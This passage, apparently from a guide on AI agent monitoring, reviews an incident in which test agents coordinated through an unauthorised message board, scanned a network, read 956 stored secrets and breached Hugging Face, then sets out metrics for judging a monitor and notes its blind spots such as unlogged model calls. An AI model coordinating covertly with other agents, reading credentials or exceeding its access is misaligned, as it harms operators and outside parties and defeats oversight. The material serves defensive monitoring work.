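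These targets could have made a difference on 19 July, when staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised it. If staff had treated the alert as severe and taken an hour for notification and checking, they would have paused the tests at about 13:00, well before the agents were reading those secrets.

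The 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision in June. Responders had found a real network scan and a plausible explanation for it, so they might have counted the alert as false and let the test continue. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Under that definition, finding the message board would have been enough reason to escalate. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

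OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test is useful, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight to recognise this kind of behaviour, so an incident that the developers had not seen would be a better test. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alerts the monitor would have raised over the same days, and that number would have affected how seriously staff took the real alert.

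### Figures to track

An operator can track a monitor's performance with five metrics. The example values are for the invented company's session monitor before any ranking or filtering, except recall, which is calculated from the 60 planted attacks.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of traffic | Monitored messages as a share of all messages, for each system separately | 99.9% of office agents, none of the test environment |
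| Recall on planted attacks | Planted attacks that analysts escalated in time, as a share of all planted attacks | 18 of 60, or 30% |
| False alerts per day | Alerts about harmless activity, estimated from a reviewed sample if analysts can't read them all | About 1,000 |
| Time to review | Time from the event to an analyst's decision, as a median and for the slowest 5% | 50 minutes and four hours |
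| Alerts never read | Alerts that nobody opened, as a share of all alerts | 866 of 1,010, or 86% |

Coverage is the hardest to measure, because missing calls leave no trace in the logs. The company needs an independent count, such as its bill for language model calls. If the bill lists 1.5 million calls in a day and the logs contain only 1.2 million, a fifth of the calls weren't logged. Some may come from agents that nobody is monitoring.

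The time from an alert to a completed review depends on how busy the analysts are. If a review takes ten minutes, meeting a 30-minute target even on average requires an average wait of at most 20 minutes. In the simple queueing model used earlier, a reviewer can then be busy no more than two-thirds of the time. The company could reserve one analyst for severe alerts and let the others work through the rest more slowly.

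Looking at only one or two of the figures can be misleading. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alerts, review times and unread alerts, but it may also reduce recall. The company should therefore repeat the planted attacks after every large change to its thresholds, filters or models, and report the results for each type of attack.

A team can also have good figures and still make bad decisions about alerts. Staff read OpenAI's June alert and traced its cause, so it would not have counted as unread. Each month, someone other than the original analyst should re-examine a sample of closed alerts, starting with those where the analyst judged the behaviour to be real but acceptable.
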